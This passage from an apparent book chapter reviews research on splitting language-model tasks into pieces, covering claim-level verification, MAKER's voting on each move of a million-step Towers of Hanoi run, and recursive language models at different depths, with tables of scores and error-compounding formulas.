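Splitting the answer into claims helped the two weakest judges by about three points on misconceptions and the others by a point or less. It hurt every judge on incomplete answers, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't include the missing ones. Factored verification also checks only the claims a summary makes, so a summary that omits the main finding can pass every check. Splitting the reference fixed the problem with incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite gained more from it than Opus 4.6 but still scored lower.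 Each judge worked in one call, so the results don't show what separate checkers would add. Zhang built the incomplete answers mechanically. In a sample of 60, splitting the answer did slightly better when he counted correct but incomplete answers as supported.

The evidence given to each checker can matter as much as the checker's strength. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B judge rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. Splitting a rumour into pieces helped when each piece came with its own hand-picked evidence, but it made no difference or did harm when every piece came with the same block of evidence. Wrong verdicts on pieces did less damage when the checker called a piece unverified than when it confidently chose the wrong side.

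Weak checkers can still do well at this one job with the right training. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) used a compressed model of 7 to 9 billion parameters to split the text into claims and a specialized model of 435 million parameters to check them. This beat similarly small systems on three of four benchmarks, but they do not claim that it beats larger ones. Instead of multiplying the claim scores, they took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, so ten claims at 95% score 95% instead of 60%. The whole text fails if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

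In some settings, splitting now causes few errors. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal health, a hand check found problems in 11 of 120 splits, most of them minor. In *FineVerify* (2026), which checks answers that models find by searching, GPT-5-mini split all 30 sampled questions faithfully. Human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of its 118 verdicts on the pieces, though most of those pieces were probably easier to judge than the subtle exaggerations in Elicit's summaries. Even so, 43% of GPT-5-mini's checks on wrong answers came back "supported", as did 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A wrong answer can meet most of a question's requirements, so a system that counts passed checks may accept it. Under George and Stuhlmüller's product, one confident failure is enough to reject it.

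## A million-step puzzle solved one move at a time (2025)

Factored verification uses extra model calls to check a finished text. Extra calls can also be used to repeat each small step and vote on the result before the next step starts, to keep mistakes from compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a task of more than a million steps, and the final sequence contained no mistakes. The researchers, from Cognizant (an IT services company) and the University of Texas at Austin, call their system MAKER. Its base node was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that gets about one step in 450 wrong, so a run without voting would contain about 2,300 mistakes.

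### The puzzle and the split

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player must move all the others to the second peg, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so D disks take 2ᴰ − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

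Researchers at Apple had used the puzzle earlier in 2025 to test models that wrote out all the moves in one text. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse on a version with shuffled disk labels, and the pattern fitted an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which also gave models the plan in advance, found that a model makes more mistakes once its context contains earlier ones. Larger models completed many more steps, but size alone did not remove this effect.

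MAKER gives every move to a fresh call to the language model. The prompt contains the rules, a worked solution for three disks, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move disk 1, the smallest, one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not move disk 1. The call returns a move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next call.

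A node therefore has to compare the top disks on three pegs and copy out twenty numbers correctly. It doesn't need the earlier moves or the length of the puzzle. The nodes form a chain instead of a tree, and each one starts from the position the previous one wrote down, so one wrong position spoils every step after it.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

For each step, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

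To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes are easier to beat when they are scattered. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it has n wrong votes, it has n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now turn every right vote in it into a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Whatever n is, the first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the totals, and the vote picks the right answer with probability

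pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

By the formula for compounding error, the chance that all s steps are right is this number raised to the power s. The table shows this chance for the twenty-disk puzzle.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead required (k) | Chance that the vote on one step fails | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
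| 90% | 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 80% |
| 90% | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |

A node that is wrong one time in ten can thus finish a million steps if it votes often enough. At p = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and below that more votes make errors more likely. With p = 0.4, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so less than 2% of the time. The 0.5 limit applies only in the worst case, when all the wrong votes agree. If they are scattered, the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one. The threshold view proposes a similar limit for human reasoners, but this one applies to each step separately.

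### Why the cost stays manageable

At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes a failed vote 99 times less likely, so the system can run about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of overall success. The required lead k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. For a target probability t of finishing without error, k is ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one otherwise, an average gain of 2p − 1. Building a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is four votes per step for p = 0.99 and k = 4, and ten for p = 0.9 and k = 8. The whole task needs about s × k/(2p − 1) calls. Since k grows like ln s, the number of calls grows like s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. At p = 0.99, a task a thousand times longer needs only one or two more votes per step.

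Larger pieces are much more expensive. If one call makes m moves, its vote counts towards the right answer only if all m are right, and the cost rises in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99 and a 95% target, Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the run, and 1,000 moves per call would multiply it by about 17,000. The formulas assume that the model is as accurate on the thousandth move of a call as on the first, so they understate the cost of long calls.

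### Choosing the base model

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested models on randomly chosen steps to estimate p. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle, and how much the calls would cost.

| Model | Wrong answers per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
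| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 1.0 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none works | none |

The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1 mini, but both needed a lead of three votes, so the choice between them depended on the price of each call. With more expensive reasoning models, even one perfect attempt at each step would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with voting. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable, which matters in an experiment with over three million calls.

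Model size did not predict accuracy well. Gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes than Kimi K2, which has a trillion. "Base strength" in this experiment means skill at following a two-line rule and copying lists, and a model's general ability is a weak predictor of that skill.

The bottom rows seem to fit the threshold view, since GPT-4.1 nano could solve the puzzle with about 100 votes per step, while no number of votes would help Llama 3.2 3B. But nobody ran nano on the full puzzle, and we can't tell from its average error rate whether it would succeed. A 36% average could mean that nano fails 36% of the time on every step, in which case voting would fix its mistakes, or that it always fails on 36% of the steps and never on the rest, in which case voting would not help.

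### Discarding suspect answers

In two independent runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times, which is some evidence that its errors were not concentrated on particular steps. Meyerson and colleagues still expected some steps to be harder than others, so MAKER discards any answer with a "red flag" and samples again. The red flags are a length over 750 tokens and the wrong format.

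Long answers are suspect because they usually mean the model has become confused. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. It then counted three legal moves when the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit on the first votes. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 answers over about 700 tokens.

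Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It mattered more for steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole puzzle should have had one or two such steps, but it had many more when a lenient program tried to repair badly formatted answers. Strict checking prevented some of these double errors.

The format check also rejects any position that does not contain each of disks 1 to 20 exactly once, which catches many copying mistakes. So ordinary code, with a fact about the puzzle built in, does part of the checking.

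With these rules and k = 3, MAKER solved the twenty-disk puzzle without an error. By the voting formula, a run with GPT-4.1 mini's estimated error rate should succeed about 99% of the time, and the one run is consistent with that. Voting settled nearly all the steps within a few rounds, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on the peg that held disk 13. The prompt lists each peg's disks from the bottom up, but in the wrong answers the model read disk 14, the first in its list, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers put 13 at the start of the peg's list and others at the end. MAKER counted the two versions as different answers, which split the wrong votes.

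Both wrong positions had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code could have rejected them without any voting. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that when a good checker exists, checking beats voting by orders of magnitude.

### When the same step fails every time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the same approach became unreliable on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other on a line with one empty cell between them, and must swap places by sliding or jumping forwards. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and made one move, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes. With o4-mini as the base model, the method solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11 (143 moves) but in only 16% at n = 12 (168 moves).

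On Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. If 167 of the 168 steps at n = 12 were always right and one was wrong 60% of the time, the average error rate would be 0.36%, and the voting formula with that average would predict success in more than 99.99% of runs. The actual success rate would be 23%, because a run can't succeed more often than its worst step does, and raising k would lower it further.

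The difficulty was in writing out the new board, not in choosing a move. When Pushkin and Abbé separated these two parts of a step, voting on the full step did about as well as voting on writing out the board for a move already chosen. o4-mini's typical mistake was to drop one red piece from a long row of them. Copying is easier in Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help here too.

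They doubt that red flags can correct systematic errors of this kind, though they did not test red flags on them. The mistakes they print suggest that counting the cells might help. An answer that omits a piece has a board one cell too short, so a program that counted the cells, as MAKER's counted the disks, would discard it. This check depends on the puzzle having a property that code can check, which an answer about a transit system does not have.

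The proposed remedy is to give each node a little more context. If the first votes on a step all agree, the system accepts the move. Otherwise, it makes calls starting from the current position and the one before it, and each call predicts the next eight moves. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made and votes on the rest. A move can be hard at the start of an answer but easy in the middle. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in half of its samples when it started there, and in all of them when it started two moves earlier. The method raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% at n = 12. It reached 76% at n = 13, where isolated steps with voting fail, but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

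GPT-5.2, the stronger model, also did better on the larger puzzles when each call could make any number of moves than when the task was split as finely as possible, into one move per call.

Repeated mistakes are also common outside puzzles. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) studied votes on competition mathematics using a standard formula, in which N attempts whose errors have an average correlation ρ count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. Giving the voters different problem-solving strategies did not fix this. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4, slightly below the 78.5 of a single ordinary call, because the runs tended to misread a scene in the same way.

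Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which favors using several models, but on other tasks models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 was right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested 28 models on four tasks and also found that errors often fall on the same cases.

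### When several answers are acceptable

Exact matching works in Towers of Hanoi because the strategy allows only one next move. Two good summaries of a chapter will almost never match word for word, so no answer would pull ahead in the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing. This adds a node that can make mistakes, and those mistakes may favour the same answer each time.

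In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents, and group answers by similarity of meaning. They work for Lyzr, an AI vendor, and claim a 14,700-fold gain in reliability. That number is the ratio of a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million, a target they borrow from manufacturing. Their argument assumes that each step has one correct answer, that errors are independent and varied, and that every step fails less than half the time. If a step fails at least half the time, they recommend splitting it further or using a more capable model.

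Finer splitting does not always help. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared systems that divided the work of deciding how value-added tax applies to a transaction. Each system grouped the same five subtasks differently, and the test used 40 invented cases with five attempts at each. Two intermediate groupings did best, with 83.0% accuracy, but their lead over the finest split was smaller than the margin the study had set in advance as meaningful. The sample is too small to show that the finest split is worse, but the results show no sign of the large advantage for finer splitting that MAKER's formulas predict for long, uniform tasks.

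Whether a good split helps also depends on the strength of the base node. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a task that experts split into separate calls to extract and calculate the figures for each investor. Compared with a vote among several attempts at the whole task, the split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and that of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1 to 36.1, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. The paper's explanation is that a split removes the errors caused by a long context but cannot help a model that already fails often on short pieces.

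### When nobody supplies the method

MAKER's prompt contained the strategy for the entire puzzle, and people had decided to make each move one step. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate carrying out a plan (execution) from finding one (insight). Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Hugh would have to find the steps himself, and a vote on how to split a problem is reliable only if a good split is the most common suggestion.

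In an appendix, Meyerson and colleagues tried letting the model find the steps. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results, and others voted on the proposals. The system then split each part again, down to a fixed depth of five. Further calls solved the smallest pieces and combined the answers, with votes at each stage. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role and enough votes, the system solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model has probably read the standard school method for breaking up long multiplication many times. Tasks without a familiar split are a harder test, and researchers have since tried recursive language models on them.

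## Recursive language models and the effect of depth (2025 and 2026)

In a recursive language model, the model writes a program that splits up its input and calls a language model on the pieces. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested this design with several base models and at several depths. It is closer to HCH than the 2021 book summarizer because the model chooses how to split its input, whereas the summarizer used a program that cut every novel the same way.

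### The prompt as a variable

The user's prompt can be any length, perhaps millions of tokens. The system stores it as a variable in a Python session that keeps its variables between commands. The root model sees only the length of the text, a short sample of it and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code, the session runs the code, and the model sees a shortened version of the printed output. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which can be a variable longer than the model could write out in one go.

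The code can also call a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. Because this is an ordinary function, the root can call it in a loop. A few lines of code can split 3,000 records into batches of 100, send each batch with the same question, and store the 30 replies without the root reading any of them. In older systems, the model has to write out every request in words, so it can delegate only a few tasks.

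In one example, GPT-5 had to answer a question using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It had to find who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, without being told the name of the stew or the town. GPT-5 guessed several names from its own knowledge, including the stew "dinengdeng" and the town of Agoo, and used code to search the documents for them. It sent one matching article to a sub-call, which returned the winner's name, and two more calls confirmed it. The run cost about eight cents. The sub-calls only had to read one article because the root knew enough about the subject to guess what to search for.

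The maximum depth determines what the root and its sub-calls can do. At depth 0, the root can run code but cannot call a model. At depth 1, it can call a model that can only answer. At depth 2 or more, a sub-call can open its own Python session and make further calls. The model decides whether to use the available depth.

The model's instructions also help it split the task by encouraging sub-calls and showing examples of cutting a text into chunks. Zhang and colleagues varied these examples and found that even those from an unrelated task greatly improved both the first attempt at a split and the final score. The nodes are not always identical copies. When GPT-5 was the root, its sub-calls went to the weaker GPT-5-mini to save money, as if Hugh consulted people less able than himself.

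### Results at depths 0 to 3

The four tests differ in how much of the text matters. BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the stew, and each answer depends on a few documents out of 1,000. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of trivia questions and has to say, for instance, whether more of them call for a number than for a definition. The questions aren't labeled by type, so the model has to classify nearly every line. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to find all pairs of users whose questions meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

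The table gives the scores for GPT-5 and for Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters. OOLONG-Pairs uses the F1 score.

| Test and root model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
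| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the gain over the model alone appears at depth 0, where the model cannot call copies of itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, the text is far too long for either model to read, and searching it with code raises GPT-5's score from 0 to 88. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best with no sub-calls. Sub-calls matter most when the root model has to understand every line, because code alone can only classify lines by keywords.

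On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's score rose with each extra level of recursion, while Qwen3-Coder's stayed near 20. GPT-5's lead grew from 27 points at depth 0 to 55 at depth 3. The test has only 20 questions, so the small changes in Qwen3-Coder's scores are probably noise, but GPT-5's 32-point rise is less likely to be.

GPT-5 achieved this rise without costing more per run than at depth 0. Its runs cost an average of 69 cents at depth 0, 33 cents at depths 1 and 2, and 39 cents at depth 3. Deeper trees apparently let it divide the work better. Qwen3-Coder's runs cost more than a dollar at every depth, though at another provider's prices, and the extra spending did not bring its results closer to GPT-5's. On the threshold view, Qwen3-Coder would fall below the threshold for this task, at least with these instructions and this budget.

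### Why extra depth hurt the weaker root

On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, a drop equivalent to eleven of the 50 questions. The depth-2 score was ten points below its score with no tree. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which stop code from running. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. Only the root writes code at depth 1, but the sub-calls also write code at depth 2, so the same weakness appears at many more nodes.

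Compounding error makes this plausible. Suppose a node that writes code fails 5% of the time. At depth 1, 95% of runs avoid such a failure. At depth 2, a root that needs answers from ten code-writing nodes avoids one only if all eleven nodes succeed, which happens about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). The 5% is invented, and the error counts come from runs at depth 1, so the explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly at greater depth.

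On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2, a gain of about 35 of the 150 questions. Syntax errors do not predict this exception. One possible reason for it is that each answer rests on a few documents, so a sub-call that fails on an irrelevant document does no harm, while on OOLONG every lost batch distorts the count. It may also help that a sub-call with its own session can search a large pile of documents instead of reading it. Keeping weak models shallow is therefore not always best.

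The root had other weaknesses in the logged runs. On some simple tasks Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls, one for each line, where GPT-5 made about ten, even though Qwen3-Coder's instructions contained an extra warning against this. In one OOLONG-Pairs run it classified the questions through sub-calls, stored the list of pairs in a variable and tried to return it in a form that the system did not accept. It then repeated the classification several times with new sub-calls, and finally wrote out a wrong answer directly instead of using the stored list.

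### Supplying the plan

To test reasoning where length is not the difficulty, Zhang and colleagues used LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made up of many interdependent subproblems. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with a recursive version at depth 1, each with and without written hints on how to decompose the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
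|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The hints tell the root not to solve anything itself. It should ask a sub-call to list the subproblems and their dependencies, then send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready. It should check each answer before another subproblem uses it, keep the checked answers in a table, and assemble the result from that table. The hints also cover problems with circular dependencies. People who knew how the benchmark builds its problems had therefore done much of the planning, as people had for MAKER's puzzle.

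Without the hints, the recursive version did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone in maths (5.6% against 26.0%) and computer science (11.0% against 40.4%). The hints warn that trying to work out the problems in the Python session "scores ~0%", and the root had probably been doing that. With the hints, the same model with the same sub-calls solved 32.0% in maths and 46.0% in computer science. The leaves could therefore answer many subproblems that the root had not sent them. Zhou and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that a hand-written split let a model solve arithmetic problems it had failed.

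The maths results do not show a benefit from isolated copies, however. GPT-5.2 scored 37.0 when it followed similar hints in a single text, five points more than the recursive system scored with hints. The recursive system gained most in logic and chess, where it was far ahead even without hints. Code is well suited to tracking a board or a set of constraints, and Zhang and colleagues report no depth-0 run on this benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the sub-calls.

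### A reproduction with two other models

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) runs the published system with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and S-NIAH. S-NIAH is a simpler test that asks the model to find one phrase hidden in a long irrelevant text. The table gives the scores.

| Test and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
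| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

On OOLONG, Kimi K2 did much better on its own than with any recursion tree. Wang concludes that recursion worsens the performance of models that already read long texts well, and that depth 2 makes models overthink. His lists were also shorter than those in the original experiment, at most 65,536 tokens instead of 131,000, so the models needed recursion less.

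There is little evidence on the effect of going from depth 1 to depth 2. Wang ran 20 questions once in each condition, so Kimi K2's fall from 60.0 to 55.0 is a difference of one question, and DeepSeek's fall from 42.1 to 33.7 is fewer than two. The drop from 86.6 to 60.0 is about five questions, which is more convincing, but the margin of error is still wide. Running time clearly increased with depth. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

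On its own, DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because, according to Wang's notes, it found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form that the scoring program expects. The rise to 42.1% at depth 1 therefore came mostly from a change in how the model presented its answers, and Wang is wrong to count it as a large gain in reasoning.

The recursive runs also lost some points because of formatting. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. At first the system could not parse any of Kimi K2's recursive runs, because the model put its thinking between markers that the program was not written to handle, and Wang had to add code to strip these out. Better interface code might recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the base model.

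One failure looks more like a problem with splitting. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, DeepSeek at depth 2 ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A sub-call that receives such a question without the right passage can only answer from memory, and the root cannot detect this.

### What a model learns from isolated contexts

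All these systems use models that learned mostly from single, continuous texts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns something different when it trains on isolated subproblems. Their recursive model follows a definition from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and works without a Python session. The model writes a subproblem between two markers, and a copy of the model opens a new context that contains only that subproblem. When the copy finishes, it returns only its answer to the parent, without its working. If the calls never return, the system has no defined answer, as in HCH.

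Yang and colleagues trained two identical small networks to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network was trained on the full record of each calculation, as in chain of thought, and the other on one subproblem at a time. Both were trained on the same calculations, none longer than 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on new calculations, grouped by their length as a multiple of that limit.

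| Training | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.25 | 1.5 to 2 | 3 to 5 | Over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated subproblems | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 76.4 |
| Full record | 99.6 | 79.0 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

The two networks were equally accurate within the training range. On calculations up to twice as long, the accuracy of the network with the full record fell close to that of guessing a digit. The other network stayed accurate because a long calculation still consists of short subproblems. It lost accuracy only when the subproblems were longer than those in training.

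A standard result explains why there is no difference within the training range. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples, and the true rule takes k bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Yang and colleagues prove that a network that reads the full record can imitate one that reads only the current subproblem, with a rule longer by at most a constant factor. If k is 1,000 bits, n is 100,000 and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.7%. Doubling the length of the rule raises the bound to 1.4%, and doubling the number of examples brings it back to 0.7%.

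The bound does not cover examples of another kind. A full record can contain shortcuts, simpler rules that happen to work in training. In one test, a number returned by an early step always equalled the final answer during training. When Yang and colleagues broke this link, the network trained on full records got 7.0% right and gave the early number in 92.7% of cases. The network trained on isolated subproblems had no access to that number and got 87.3% right.

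They also prove that such a shortcut must fail somewhere. Suppose a rule reads the full record, fits the training data and is shorter than any correct rule that reads only the subproblem. If it gave the same answers when it saw only the subproblem, it would itself be a correct rule of that kind, but none that short exists. So its answer to at least one subproblem in the training data must change when the surrounding text is removed.

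This is the best argument so far for isolating Hugh's copies, and it fits the finding of Radhakrishnan and colleagues that isolation protects a model from misleading hints. But the networks were tiny and learned only arithmetic, and the training data specified how to split each problem. Every subproblem also contained all the information its solver needed, which is rarely true of subquestions about a stew festival or a transit system.

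### Training a model to delegate

Small models make poor roots because they write poor code. To see whether training could fix this, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had Qwen3-Coder act as root on 750 long-text tasks, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. They kept about 1,000 of the 2,250 recorded runs, repaired common mistakes in them and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the root's steps. As a recursive model, the trained Qwen3-8B scored a median of 28.3% higher on the four tests than it had before training, though the training tasks were unrelated to the tests. It also ran more than three times as fast.

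The training covered only the root's job, since a leaf's job is much like answering an ordinary question. The small model learned how a larger one delegates, whereas in iterated amplification the model learns to give the whole tree's answer without the tree. The trained model came close to the scores of GPT-5 working alone on three of the four tests, but that is a modest standard, because GPT-5 alone scored between 0 and 44 on all four.

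A later study, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), allows a cleaner comparison of base models. It tested the weaker Qwen3-30B and the stronger, newer Qwen3.8-27B on eight demanding long-text benchmarks, with the recursive systems running at depth 1. The table gives the average scores.

| System | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
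| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive, trained on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The recursive system lowered the weaker model's score by 7 points and raised the stronger model's by 16. The weaker model made about eight times as many sub-calls (697 per task, compared with 87), so its lower score was not due to making too few. After training, the weaker model scored slightly higher with recursion than it had without recursion, but still lower than the stronger model without recursion.

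The same study trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 worked examples of the root's job and about 1,500 of a sub-call's. The resulting model, RLM-27B, was a better root. It averaged 58.5, delegated in 97% of its runs instead of 43%, and needed about a third as many turns. But Claude Opus 5.5 had studied separate examples from each family of tasks, found a program that would solve them, and built the practice tasks around that program. The improvement therefore measures how well a model carries out splits that a stronger model found.

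Other researchers train models on more of the steps in recursive decomposition. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate work to copies of itself and how to communicate with them. They report that it can then solve much harder tasks than those it trained on. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) treats splitting, solving and judging subtasks as three abilities of one model, and presents evidence that each needs its own training signal. If so, a model that gets better at solving subtasks will not automatically get better at splitting or judging them.

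Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also tested greater depth directly. They chained four tasks together, so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next, and allowed two attempts at each. The tasks came from a set of 87 that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and the untrained Qwen3.8-27B solved 57.7% of the time. Without a hint, both models worked through the chain in one context. In a second version, a hint told the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy. In a third, the model had trained on examples of handing tasks off this way. The table gives the percentage of chains solved completely.

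| Model | One context | Hint to delegate | Trained to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| RLM-27B | 55.2 | 47.2 | 77.5 |

RLM-27B solves 97.5% of individual tasks, so it should finish about 90% of chains even with a single attempt at each task. In one context it finished only 55.2%, so carrying the record of earlier tasks lowered its score substantially, and fresh copies recovered more than half of that loss. The hint alone lowered both models' scores. Training to delegate halved the score of the model that was still unreliable on individual tasks, because a fresh copy lets a node start its task without the record of earlier ones but does not make it better at solving the task.

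## What the six cases show about base strength

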